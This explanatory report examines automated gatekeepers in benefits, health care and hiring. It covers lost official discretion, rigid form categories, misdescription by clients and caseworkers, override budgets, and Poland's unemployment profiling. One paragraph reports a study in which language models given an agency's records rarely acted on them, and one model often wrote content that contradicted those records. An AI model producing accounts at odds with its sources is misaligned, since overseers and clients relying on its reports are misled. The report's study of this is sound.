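# Automated gatekeepers and client misrepresentation: lost discretion, refusal, exclusion and appeal

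## Automated gatekeepers and the claim under examination

An automated gatekeeper is software that decides, or largely decides, whether a person gets access to a service, a payment or a member of staff. This report calls the person seeking access the client, though organisations may say claimant, patient, applicant or customer. Receptionists, benefit clerks and personnel departments have always turned some people away, usually with written rules to consult. Benefit agencies, health services, employers and companies now leave a growing share of that work to software, which often produces its result before the client has spoken to anyone.

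Timothy Scott, a social-work scholar, used the phrase "automated gatekeeping" in a July 2026 opinion article about Connecticut's benefits offices. Scott imagines a veteran whose prepaid phone runs out of data partway through uploading an income document. A caseworker might once have used common sense and kept the benefit going while the veteran sorted out the problem. An eligibility system may record only a missing document, and the case moves towards closure.

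Complaints like this one have given rise to a broader argument that screening by software removes the officials who could weigh an unusual case. According to this argument, people then misdescribe themselves, those who cannot or will not do so are shut out, and appeal is a weak remedy. How well the argument applies depends partly on the screening software, which now varies widely.

### Three kinds of gatekeeper

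The simplest automated gatekeeper is a rule engine behind a form. Someone writes the conditions in advance, a client or an official fills in the form, and the software compares the answers with the conditions and returns a yes, a no or a level of support. *AI and Government Workers* (Shorey, 2025) uses the older name, expert system, for programs that turn the procedures of human practitioners into code. The conditions change only when a person edits them, and many people would not call such a system artificial intelligence. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) does count it as AI, because simple and sophisticated systems share the same risks: errors in turning rules into code, faulty input that a human reader might have spotted, and the loss of anyone's ability to apply judgement to specific circumstances.

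Australia uses a rule engine, the Integrated Assessment Tool, to allocate government-funded home care for older people. An assessor enters information about the older person, and an algorithm assigns one of eight funding levels, as the aged-care news site HelloCare (2025) reported. The health department says the process is rule-based and not AI, and the Australian National Audit Office, in *Aged Care Single Assessment System*, also calls it a rules-based algorithm. Assessors lost the power to adjust the result on 1 November 2025, a Senate inquiry heard, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that assessors have no legal authority to replace a result even when they judge it clinically inappropriate, as EconoTimes reported in *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges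 Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department argues that funds are limited and that a standard method distributes them consistently. The Inspector-General of Aged Care, in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), accepts that consistency is the aim but holds that the tool also rations care. The software decides even though a trained person takes part throughout, so human involvement alone does not take a system outside the definition.

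A fixed rule can also be hard to understand. De Liban successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm that set people's hours of home care under Medicaid (the public health insurance for people on low incomes). De Liban told Axios that for more than a year and a half after it began using the algorithm, the state had nobody on staff who could explain how it worked (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026).

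A statistical score is based on patterns that a machine-learning program finds in past cases, not on a list of written conditions. Developers train the program on many cases whose outcomes they know. It then gives each new case a number that estimates how closely the case resembles those that turned out to be fraudulent, mistaken or urgent. Staff or other software act on the number, usually by working down from the highest scores or by setting a cutoff.

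Several American states now use such tools on applications for SNAP, the federal food-aid programme. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* describes two. Nevada's software gives each potential error a risk score so that caseworkers can first check the cases most likely to contain mistakes. Michigan's combines AI with fixed rules, and in three months it reviewed 17,500 cases before approval. Officials in both states say that caseworkers still make the decisions. Whether the software "largely decides" then depends on how often caseworkers overrule it, and Michigan has not disclosed even how often its flags are wrong. Scores are reaching health care too. A British trial, listed in the ISRCTN registry as *AI triage in general practice*, tests whether software can identify the urgent requests that patients send to their doctor's surgery online.

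A conversational agent answers clients who type or speak in their own words. Older chatbots match keywords to a prewritten answer, and Shorey notes that the state of Georgia wrote just 30 question-and-answer pairs to cover the "vast majority" of what people asked. Generative agents compose each reply with a language model. They can recognise many more phrasings of a question, but they can also give wrong answers that nobody has checked. Neither sort usually awards or refuses a benefit, but both control access to the people who do.

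The telephone line of the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, illustrates the scale of automated gatekeeping. Since April 2025 a voice bot has answered calls, and callers with a complicated problem can try to get past it by saying "agent", according to AARP's *How AI Is Changing Social Security Customer Service*. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025) found that automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in the 2024 fiscal year and almost 2.9 million a month in the 2025 fiscal year. AARP reports a lower figure from agency data for September 2025 alone, 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls. Some of the gap may exist because the agency counted automated responses instead of calls until it corrected this in April 2025.

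The auditors judged that the service had improved overall. About 25 million calls in the year still ended without service because callers hung up in the queue, missed a callback, never got one or met a busy line. Those are mostly failures of capacity, but a refusal by the bot looks different. A legal-aid lawyer in Philadelphia told AARP that the bot had disconnected clients after classing their question as answered, but also said it had improved dramatically since its launch.

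### How far they have spread

Many working systems mix the three kinds, and public descriptions often call them only "AI". Pressure to automate American benefits is rising because Medicaid and SNAP will have stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks from 2027. Axios reports that states are giving some of the extra work to software. Some are launching chatbots to answer Medicaid eligibility questions, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit information when they start an unemployment claim.

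England's health service is adding an AI triage tool to the NHS App to direct patients to a suitable service, according to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*. The plan is to reach 200,000 patients in the first year and every user of the app by April 2028, The Next Web reported in *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*. The tool could direct patients to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, community services or self-care advice, according to the doctors' magazine Pulse. Patients will keep their existing ways of contacting a practice, so they can still telephone if they think the tool has sent them to the wrong place. A commercial product, Smart Triage, already serves more than 200 practices and networks, which together have about three million patients, Digital Health reported in *AI tool allows a million patients to book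 appointments via NHS App*.

The American example is more restrictive. Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, requires advance approval, called prior authorisation, for certain treatments. Hongo (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Experiment* that AI began to be used to evaluate these requests in January 2026. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*, draw on government records to report delays, denials of care and harm to patients. They write for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group that sued to get information about the programme and wants stronger legal limits on automated decisions.

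Employers use all three kinds. An online application may disqualify a candidate on a single answer, such as whether they have the right to work in the country. A score may then rank the remaining CVs, and a chatbot or recorded video interview may come before any conversation with a recruiter. For customer service, businesses such as airlines, banks and shops tend to use conversational agents, which customers deal with before they reach staff.

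### Two kinds of error, and a carer

Counts of calls and users show how far the software has spread, but not how often it gets a case wrong. It can turn away someone the service exists to help, which is a wrongful refusal, or let in someone the service does not exist to help, which is a wrongful admission. Both definitions depend on the purpose of the service, so software can apply its rule correctly and still refuse wrongfully. A person who fails the rule may have no legal entitlement, which would make the refusal correct in law. "Wrongful" here means that the rule's result differs from what its makers wanted.

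An invented example shows the gap. A programme pays people who look after a disabled or ill relative, and is meant to support those who can't hold a regular job because of this care. To qualify, a carer must give at least 35 hours of care in an ordinary week. One carer gives 30 hours in an ordinary week and 50 in a bad one. The bad weeks come without warning, and no employer will accept them. She is one of the people the programme is meant to support, but the form has one numeric box for weekly hours and no space for explanation.

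If she truthfully enters 30, the software refuses her, but it would admit her if she entered 35. The figure is 50 in her bad weeks, but the question isn't about those weeks. Her average depends on how often they come (with one week in four it would be exactly 35), but the rule does not use an average. A chatbot in front of the form would let her explain all this, but the explanation would change nothing if the rule received only the number. An official with the time to listen and the power to act might have paid her, though plenty of officials would have looked at the 30 and refused.

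Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At 30 hours, the programme would admit this carer, but also some people who give a steady 30 hours every week and could manage a job around it. At 40, it would keep those people out but refuse more carers like her. Better information can reduce both errors at once. A second question, about bad weeks, would distinguish her from carers with a steady 30 hours, though it would lengthen the form and give somebody one more answer to check.

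Organisations do not monitor the two errors equally. The main measure of error in SNAP, which was 10.62 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year, combines overpayments with underpayments. As one of the commentators in Blake's article points out, it leaves out eligible people whom a state wrongly turned down; a separate measure covers them. Most states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will eventually have to pay part of the cost of benefits themselves, so their costs will depend on a measure that omits wrongful refusals. Wrongful refusals can also go unrecorded, because someone who believes a refusal and goes away leaves little trace. In Australia, the Ombudsman's investigation did not establish how often the aged-care tool gave people an incorrect result.

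### The claim in seven steps

The argument about automated gatekeepers usually arrives in one piece. Taken apart, it makes seven assertions.

1. Automation removes the discretion to hear facts that the form does not list, or moves it to people whom the client never meets, such as the designers of the form. Discretion means an official's recognised room to choose between outcomes in a case the rules do not settle.
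2. Fixed categories fit some truthful cases badly. A fixed category is a class with set entry conditions that the gate applies without hearing any other fact, and "at least 35 hours in an ordinary week" is one.
3. Some people with good claims therefore gain by misdescribing themselves. The carer gets nothing for writing 30 and a payment for writing 35.
4. People do this more readily to a machine than to a person.
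5. Refusals that clients cannot answer teach them which description works. After a refusal at 30 hours and no chance to reply, the carer knows which number to change.
6. The gate shuts out those who cannot or will not misdescribe themselves, and the countermeasures that organisations adopt against false answers also hit honest people.
7. Appeal does not repair this.

Any of these claims could be false while most of the others hold. Officials may never have had much discretion, in which case a clerk with a paper form would also have refused the carer, and the rule would be to blame rather than the software. People may also be as honest with a machine as with a clerk. The carer would still gain by writing 35, but automation would not have added to the temptation. A tribunal that promptly listened to her account of the bad weeks would remove much of the harm, but the earlier claims could still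 be true.

Some parts of the claim are more closely linked. If the categories fitted every truthful case, nobody with a good claim could gain from a false description. But exclusion depends very little on the psychology. The carer who truthfully writes 30 goes without the payment whether or not anyone else is lying.

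## Discretion and where it goes when screening is automated

The first step of the argument is that automation removes discretion or moves it to people whom the client never meets. This assumes that front-line officials had discretion to begin with. Lipsky (1980) gave the standard account of these officials in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*. They are public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal with clients directly and decide their cases. Researchers still use Lipsky's term for them, street-level bureaucrats. Lipsky argued that they make policy as well as carry it out, because their daily decisions and routines add up to what an agency does for people.

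### Why rules leave gaps

Lipsky gives several reasons why no agency can remove discretion from these jobs. Some situations are too complicated for a set of instructions, and no manual could tell a police officer how to handle every hostile encounter. Other tasks require officials to respond to the individual. Most people want a judge to consider the circumstances of an offence and a teacher to notice what one child can do, so they want compassion from public agencies as well as impartiality. Lipsky's less flattering reason is that discretion raises officials' opinion of themselves and encourages clients to believe that their well-being depends on the official in front of them.

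Adding rules does not reliably reduce discretion. The welfare regulations of Lipsky's day were so extensive and changed so often that officials could follow only the most basic ones consistently and had to pick among the rest. Zacka (2018), a political theorist, spent eight months doing fieldwork in an anti-poverty agency in the north-eastern United States. He similarly observes that the directives such agencies receive are often vague or conflicting, and that front-line staff have to decide what they mean.

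Lipsky's claim has limits, because legislators and senior administrators set benefit levels and eligibility categories, and some front-line jobs, such as handling gun permit applications, involve little discretion. A clerk with a paper form would have had no recognised power to waive the carer's 35-hour threshold. But the clerk might have had some say in smaller matters, such as what counts as an ordinary week or whether sitting up at night with a relative counts as care, and that could have been enough for her to qualify.

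Even officials who have discretion rarely have the time to use it well. Lipsky describes officials who start out wanting to respond to individuals but whose caseloads force them to deal with people in bulk. Police officers learn to recognise types of confrontation and handle each in a set way, and teachers learn techniques for managing a whole class. At best these shortcuts treat the public fairly on the whole, but at worst they turn into favouritism and stereotyping. Clients also have to guess how much attention they can safely ask for, since demanding it may antagonise the official and waiting quietly may mean that nobody notices what is unusual about their case.

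Human screening compares less favorably with automated screening than people in the debate over automated gatekeepers tend to assume. Many of the people whom software now screens would otherwise have met a hurried official who sorted them into rough categories. The official could still make an exception for a case that stood out, but it is hard to know how often that happened, because an exception made quietly at a counter leaves as little trace as a refusal.

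### From the counter to the software team

In 2002 Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis argued that computers were turning large agencies from street-level organisations into screen-level and then system-level ones. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) retells that history and updates it with Dutch examples.

In the street-level organisation, officials worked through applications one at a time and usually knew the applicant. Many areas of Dutch policy had almost no detailed rules, and until the end of the 1980s there was no independent judge for administrative disputes, so officials relied on office custom. At first, computers did little more than print the officials' decisions legibly. Later the software supplied standard paragraphs of reasons, and after that it contained the decision rules. By then the official had become a screen-level bureaucrat, who typed in the information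 from the form and checked the result. Any remaining discretion lay in how the official read the form and what they typed.

During the 1990s agencies also automated the typing, and clients began to fill in the forms themselves over the internet. In the resulting system-level organisation, the people who build and maintain the software do the central work, although they never see individual cases. Agencies may even adapt the law to make it easier to program.

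In the Netherlands, a computer already decided 77 per cent of child benefit applications in 2014, in a scheme with just under two million claimants. It also decided about 90 per cent of the 11 million tax returns that people submitted each year. Officials handled the rest, which were cases the software had marked as possible fraud and, for child benefit, those with an international element and too little data. Software therefore now controls who reaches the remaining officials. If a family's circumstances are unusual but its data look ordinary, nothing triggers a referral to an official.

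According to Zouridis and colleagues, the new discretion lies with software developers and data analysts. Developers choose which data to use, which agencies' records to link, and which loopholes in the legislation to close or leave open. The Dutch agency that collects traffic fines put a small group of developers in a separate building near its main operations and left them free to devise improvements. Data analysts look for the patterns that mark a tax return as risky or safe. Ministers and senior managers keep formal authority and must approve each change, but Zouridis and colleagues found that political control of this work was still quite limited.

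Calling this the same discretion in a new place is slightly misleading. An official with discretion chooses between outcomes for a person whose case is already in front of them, while a developer chooses in advance for everybody who will ever fit a description, which is closer to writing the rule. This is sometimes better for the client. A developer could add the question about bad weeks to the carer's form and so help every carer like her, which no clerk could do. But the developer would first have to learn that such carers exist, and the carers have no way of telling them.

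The account also applies only to large agencies that make routine decisions on matters such as benefits, taxes and fines, and does not cover police work, social work, schools or courts. Dutch child benefit is unusually easy to automate because the state already records births and most parents only have to check an application that the computer has filled in. A programme that depends on how many hours someone spends looking after a relative has no such record to use.

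### Whether technology removes discretion or supports it

Other researchers doubt that discretion leaves the front line so completely. Aurélien Buffat, a public administration scholar, gave the two positions their usual names in 2015. The curtailment thesis is that technology reduces the discretion of front-line officials. The enablement thesis is that technology is only one of several influences and can also give officials and clients new ways to act.

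More evidence supports the view that information systems curtail officials' discretion. According to *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026), systematic reviews covering four decades find that these systems standardise procedure and tighten monitoring. *Can Robots Understand Welfare?*, by Considine, McGann and colleagues, gives part of the reason. In Australia's employment services, administrators can open a client's record at any time, and officials who know this keep closer to the rules. The paper also describes an online service designed to do without officials for most jobseekers. Clients report their job-search activity on a digital dashboard, and those who fail to do so automatically collect demerit points that can lead to a penalty. Only people with the most complex difficulties keep a human adviser.

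Supporters regard this as an improvement. Considine and colleagues quote two scholars of digital government, Peter André Busch and Helle Zinner Henriksen, on closing the gap between "policy as written" and "policy as performed". Officials can depart from written policy out of laziness or prejudice, but an official could have paid the carer only by departing from it.

One child-welfare agency in Wisconsin offers evidence for both theses. In *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, Saxena and Guha (2023) report on two years of fieldwork there, during which Saxena observed 80 team meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The state required the agency to use CANS, a tool that turns answers to 104 questions about a foster child into a recommended level of care and a rate of pay for the foster parents. Four-fifths of the interviewees said they had to use the placement CANS recommended, even though children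 were more likely to do well with relatives. The tool also did not account for how few foster homes were available, and caseworkers then had to do extra work to repair the plans it disrupted.

The agency had also built its own tool, 7ei, to help staff plan services around what a child had been through. Saxena and Guha conclude that it improved outcomes for families, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly. The same caseworkers who lost discretion to the first tool gained support from 7ei, and the difference seems to lie in who designed each tool and whether staff had to obey it. The study covers a single agency, and the researchers deliberately interviewed its more experienced staff, who may have had the most discretion to lose.

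### Officials who work around the software

Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 Dutch study by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that automation had hidden front-line discretion without moving it elsewhere. Officials could still exercise discretion in ways that managers no longer saw. The simplest way to do this is to control what goes into the computer.

Jennifer Raso, a legal scholar, documented how caseworkers in Ontario's social-assistance programme entered data so that the software gave the result they thought right. They had lost the power to decide a case directly, so they chose the description from which the software would calculate. Zouridis and colleagues similarly describe the screen-level official as someone whose remaining discretion consisted of manipulating information to reach the desired outcome.

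Officials found ways round rules before they had computers. Lipsky describes how doctors did so in the hospitals of the Veterans Administration, which cared for former members of the American armed forces. The hospitals were not allowed to treat outpatients, partly to avoid competing with private practice. The one exception, called Pre-Bedcare, was for people who needed something like a blood test before an expected admission. Few of the patients listed under Pre-Bedcare were ever admitted. Doctors seem to have used it to treat people who didn't need a bed, by pretending they would be admitted later.

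Lipsky inferred this from what happened when the rule changed. Pre-Bedcare numbers fell sharply once the Veterans Administration created a new category that openly allowed outpatient treatment. At one hospital, the new category took in 148 patients in its first five months, while Pre-Bedcare fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients transferred directly from Pre-Bedcare to the new category. Doctors no longer had to misdescribe patients to get them the same treatment.

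These cases complicate the argument about automated gatekeepers, which usually assumes that the client misrepresents the case. A caseworker who enters a figure they believe is false misrepresents the case to the software, even if the client has been truthful. This arrangement has considerable advantages for the client. The carer would get a hearing, meaning a stage at which someone with power to change the outcome listens to facts that the form did not ask for. She could explain the bad weeks honestly, and a caseworker who knew the software would work out what to enter.

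When the same form moves online, the carer has to do the caseworker's part herself. She knows less than the caseworker about what the software will accept, and she may face a penalty if she gets it wrong. In such an office, automation would have shifted the misdescription that already took place from officials to clients.

The practice has serious drawbacks even when officials act out of kindness. It helps only clients whose caseworker is sympathetic, and the programme's records will show a carer who gives 35 hours a week, so nobody reviewing the threshold can see that it excluded people it was meant for. Raso's study and Lipsky's example show that the practice occurs in quite different institutions when officials think a rule produces the wrong result and can still choose the words or numbers to which it is applied, but they do not establish how common it is.

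### Overrides as a scarce budget

Many agencies describe their software as advisory and let officials override it. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, point out that overrides are limited. An official who gives one household a place in scarce housing cannot give that place to another, and managers will notice an official who makes frequent exceptions.

Their mathematical model treats this as a problem of saving and spending. In each of T periods, two households arrive and one place is available. The default rule gives the place to the household that is worse off. The official can override the rule and give it to the household that would benefit more, but can do so only K times in all. The best policy is to override only when the gain reaches a certain threshold. With τ periods and k overrides left, counting the current period, that threshold is

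V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1),

where V is the total benefit that the official can expect from a given position onwards. The expression gives the value of having one more override in hand for the remaining periods.

Suppose, for example, that an official has one override left and two periods in which to use it. In each period, there is a one-in-two chance that overriding would gain nothing, a one-in-four chance that it would gain 4 units of benefit, and a one-in-four chance that it would gain 16. Saving the override for the second period is worth 5 units on average, so in the first period the official should use it for a gain of 16 but not for a gain of 4. In the latter case, the official refuses a household that would have benefited more than the one that gets the place.

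Pokharel and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of distributions, the overall size of the gains does not affect how often an official overrides. If every gain were ten times as big, the threshold for overriding would also rise tenfold. The rate depends instead on the shape of the distribution. When a few cases involve enormous gains, such as keeping a family out of immediate danger, a good official saves overrides for them. There is less reason to wait if the gains are all of similar size.

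The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014, when caseworkers chose between emergency shelter and the scarcer transitional housing, which came with more support. The caseworkers relied on professional judgement and had no official formula to override, so the researchers trained a simple decision tree on 34 facts about each household to reconstruct the usual practice. They counted each departure from the tree's prediction as an override. Some of these departures may only reflect information that the caseworker had but that was missing from the tree's data.

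Overrides did follow the supply of places. When the tree predicted transitional housing, the odds that a caseworker would send someone to a shelter instead were about 5 per cent lower for each extra household that had left transitional housing in the previous week (odds ratio 0.952). Generous overrides rose slightly when transitional places opened up, but that result was statistically weak. The odds of an override of either kind were 24 per cent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Pokharel and colleagues warn that the Monday pattern could come from weekend staffing or a different mix of cases, and that the link with capacity fits any theory in which discretion responds to scarcity.

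Whether an unusual client gets an exception can depend on how many places came free that week, which has nothing to do with the client. A formal power to override therefore guarantees less than it appears to, and the same may be true of human review of automated decisions in general.

### Software and the case nobody foresaw

So far the software has only been something that officials obey or work around. *Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) gives a reason to doubt that software could exercise the discretion itself. An official who meets a new kind of case can stop, ask what the rule is for, and adjust their understanding of it before deciding. An algorithm applies the boundary it already has, and can improve only after it has made a decision and somebody has flagged the decision as wrong.

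Facebook changed its ban on nudity after mothers protested in 2008 about the removal of breastfeeding photographs. Moderators then had to decide whether pictures counted as breastfeeding if the baby was not actually feeding or the child was older. They argued about each new sort of picture and worked out where the line should go. The image-recognition software that later took over part of this work simply classified each picture according to its training. YouTube's software mistakenly withheld advertising income from videos with the word "transgender" in the title. The same videos earned money normally once their makers removed the word, so YouTube had in effect taught honest people to describe their work less accurately.

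Alkhatib and Bernstein argue that collecting more data does not solve the problem, because the combination of facts that makes a case unusual may be so rare that ten times as much data would contain only one more example. Passing uncertain cases to a person helps only in part, because software can be confident and wrong when nothing in a case indicates that it differs in kind from the unusual cases the software has already processed.

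The argument applies well to statistical scores and even more strongly to rule engines. It is less clear how well it applies to language models, because a client can tell one about a circumstance nobody anticipated and the model can take it into account without retraining. This answers part of Alkhatib and Bernstein's objection, but the model's judgements may still be inconsistent or fail to serve the programme's purpose.

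Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested this with data on households in St. Louis that had sought help with homelessness between 2021 and 2024. They showed language models the answers two households had given to official questionnaires and asked which household should have transitional housing. Each model compared about 40 per cent of all possible pairs, and the researchers combined its answers into a full ranking. They then repeated the procedure to see whether the model would produce the same ranking. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

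| Group | Households | Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 325 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 698 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 561 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A household's place in the queue therefore depended heavily on which run it was in. The models' rankings also correlated only weakly, between −0.20 and 0.22, with the two official vulnerability scores used in St. Louis. Some of that disagreement may be because the instructions mentioned need but did not tell the models to put the most vulnerable household first, which is what the official scores are for.

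The official scores were themselves only modest predictors of which households received intensive help. Pokharel and colleagues measured how well each ranking predicted this, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance. For single adults, the main official score reached 0.69 and Llama 0.62. For families and young people, no ranking exceeded 0.57, and the official scores were about as uninformative as the models. Caseworkers evidently decided on other grounds, including whether a suitable place was free that day.

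These results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. To protect the households' privacy, the researchers used only models that could run on their own computers, and both were small and are now old. In a companion experiment with ten published pairs of household profiles, larger models mostly gave the same answer when shown the same pair again. But they did not apply one principle across different pairs, sometimes favouring the needier household and sometimes the one more likely to stay housed. Members of the public had been inconsistent in the same way.

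Discretion also involves noticing that something needs a decision. Kozachek and Srivastava gave ten language models the working files of an invented public service, such as a hospital planning its wards, with open instructions like "Do what you want." The models read the records in 96.9 per cent of these runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7 per cent. Asking them to check the files for what needed doing made hardly any difference. Under that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger models, worked on the open problems in the files in 87 per cent of its runs, but in 35 per cent it wrote something that contradicted the records. The study involved no clients, and most of the models were small or dated, but it suggests that an agency cannot assume a language model will act on an unusual fact just because it has read it.

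### The case against discretion

Some clients benefit when gatekeepers lose discretion, although the argument about automated gatekeepers treats this as a loss to clients. In December 1968 the Boston Housing Authority, under federal pressure, tried to racially integrate its housing projects by taking discretion away from its staff. Under the new rule, applicants would receive offers only in the three projects with the most vacancies, and anyone who refused all three would return to the bottom of the waiting list.

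Lipsky describes how staff defeated the plan. Many wanted to go on serving the elderly, poor white tenants who lived in the better projects. They told favoured applicants how to have their applications treated as emergencies and processed everybody else's in the ordinary way. Files went missing, so staff could act on the ones they happened to find. Project managers failed to report vacancies, or showed unwanted applicants only the unattractive or unsafe flats. Software that made the three offers automatically would have blocked several of these tactics, but it would not have revealed the hidden vacancies, because the managers would still have supplied the data.

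Prejudice can also become an office custom that nobody regards as a choice. Zouridis and colleagues report that Dutch officials once gave women smaller student grants than men, assuming that women could sew their own clothes. Officials also sort clients by whether they seem respectful or deserving. In Lipsky's most extreme example, prison guards filed damaging reports on inmates for "silent insolence", which could mean just a dirty look.

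Discretion can produce unequal results even when the official is fair. Alkhatib and Bernstein note that women are less likely than men to ask for exceptions, so an official who grants every reasonable request may still favour men. The carer would have to know that she could ask, and then explain herself well to a stranger. Everyone who fills in a form at least answers the same question. For such reasons, Zouridis and colleagues judge that automation has made large agencies faster and, in many respects, more equitable, and that the biases of individual officials no longer affect who gets a benefit.

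That judgement holds for individual officials, but bias can also get in through the data and the design. Saxena and Guha cite research on a tool that scores reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The tool's recommendations were racially biased, and the staff who took the calls reduced the bias by overriding them. A biased score affects everyone the agency screens, not just the clients of one official, although investigators can test it on thousands of cases at once.

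Defenders of discretion also question whether an agency could do without it. Zacka, in *When the State Meets the Street*, argues that public policy works properly only if officials can act as sensible moral agents, who interpret vague directives and find compromises between conflicting values. If officials do not do this work, the people who write the software will do it in advance, or it will go undone. Considine and colleagues accept that automation can make services more consistent, but argue that agencies must weigh this against responding to people's particular circumstances.

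Consistency also depends on which facts the rule takes into account. Treating the carer like someone with a steady 30 hours is equal treatment only if her bad weeks make no difference.

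## Fixed categories and the truthful answers they cannot hold

Fixed categories, such as "at least 35 hours of care in an ordinary week", fit some truthful cases badly. The makers of the carer's programme could instead have written a rule with exceptions, such as 35 hours, or 25 if the relative needs care at night. Software can apply that just as easily, because the exception is also a set condition, so the rule is still a fixed category with more branches. But an open exception, such as "or other good reason", requires somebody to decide what a good reason is. A standard, such as "reasonable need for support", leaves nearly everything to that kind of decision. It states what the programme is for, and the official works out which facts matter in each case.

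### Why rules misfire and agencies still use them

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why rules do not fit their purposes exactly. In his example, a dog annoys a restaurant's customers, so the owner puts up a sign saying "No dogs allowed". The sign covers too much, because it keeps out quiet dogs and guide dogs, and too little, because it does nothing about other nuisances. The owner could ignore the sign whenever it failed to serve its purpose, but then it would only be advice. For Schauer, people are following a rule only if they apply it even when it gives the wrong result. The carer with 30 hours is one of those cases. A better rule would refuse fewer people like her, but any rule would give the wrong result for somebody.

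In "Rules versus Standards" (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow asked when a rule is cheaper than a standard. A rule costs more to write because its makers must settle its content in advance, while a standard costs more to apply because officials must work out its content case by case. A rule therefore tends to be cheaper when the same question comes up often.

Suppose a rule costs $200,000 more to write than a standard but saves $40 of officials' time on each case. It breaks even after 5,000 cases. If the rule also leads to two more mistakes per hundred cases, at $1,000 each, the saving falls to $20 a case and the rule breaks even after 10,000 cases. A national benefit program soon handles that many. But the agency keeps the savings on staff time, while refused clients bear much of the cost of the mistakes.

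Kaplow also warned against comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard. A rule can be as detailed as its makers like, and a hurried official applying a standard may consider only two facts.

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star considered classification from the perspective of people put in the wrong category. Their most extreme case is apartheid South Africa, where officials could assign members of one family to different races, making it illegal for them to live together. Bowker and Star called the strain on people whose lives conflict with their official categories "torque". Benefit rules have more defensible purposes, but a person in the wrong category still bears the consequences.

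### Four faults in a form

At least four different faults can make a form fit a truthful case badly, and they need different repairs.

A missing option leaves the client with no true answer to choose. Polish job offices asked unemployed people what made it hard for them to find work. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) found that the list of 22 answers included neither homelessness nor a criminal record, although clients kept mentioning both. Sometimes a service removes an option it once offered. For *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people who worked with a Swedish online clinic. One said that patients with mental health problems used to be able to choose between a psychologist and a doctor, and that they often ended up with the wrong one after the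 clinic removed the choice. Adding an option is usually easy, but an "other" box helps only if someone reads what people write in it.

The carer's problem is a threshold on hours that vary. A question about how her hours vary might help her, as might a rule based on her average over several months, but more options would not.

If a question can be read in two ways, a client can give two truthful answers that lead to different results. When a form asks for hours of care, one carer counts the hours she lies awake in case her relative needs help, and another counts only the hours she is on her feet. The software treats them differently even though their circumstances may be identical. Designers can find this fault by testing the wording on clients before they launch the form.

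The fourth fault occurs when an answer ends the form before the client reaches a question that would have changed the result. Some forms stop early for good reason, as when a patient reports chest pain and needs an ambulance. But if the carer's form closed as soon as she entered 30, she would never see a later question about bad weeks. The fault would lie in the order of the questions, even if each one were clear.

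### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, job offices throughout Poland used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compares the algorithm with the law, which set something close to a standard. Parliament's statute required help appropriate to a person's needs, and a ministerial regulation listed 15 factors to consider but did not assign them weights. The software replaced these factors with 24 questions, each with a fixed list of answers. It took eight answers from the person's registration record, and a counsellor entered the other 16 during an interview.

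An answer could score up to 8 points, and a higher total meant that the person seemed harder to employ. The table gives some of the scores that Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska published in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*

| Question | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason for registering | Offers of suitable work | 0 |
| | Health insurance | 4 |
| | A pre-retirement benefit | 8 |
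| Reason to work, apart from income | Professional and personal development | 0 |
| | Providing for oneself or one's family | 1 |
| | Other people's expectations | 6 |
| A minimum-wage job or no job | Take the job | 0 |
| | Take it under certain conditions | 1 |
| | Stay out of work | 7 |

Being a woman added one point. Out of a possible 155 points, a total above 22 put a person in profile II, and a total above 59 put them in profile III.

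Profile II gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs. People in profile I could mainly use job placement. Those in profile III lost access to the regular programmes, and the special ones meant for them hardly existed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this may have affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. The one advantage of profile III was free health insurance without any duty to look for work.

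Many people registered partly to get insurance, and fewer than 17 per cent of the unemployed received unemployment benefit. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the questionnaire accepted only the main one. Somebody who wanted both a job and insurance therefore had to leave out one of their true reasons. Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), noted that 21 of the form's 24 questions allowed only one answer.

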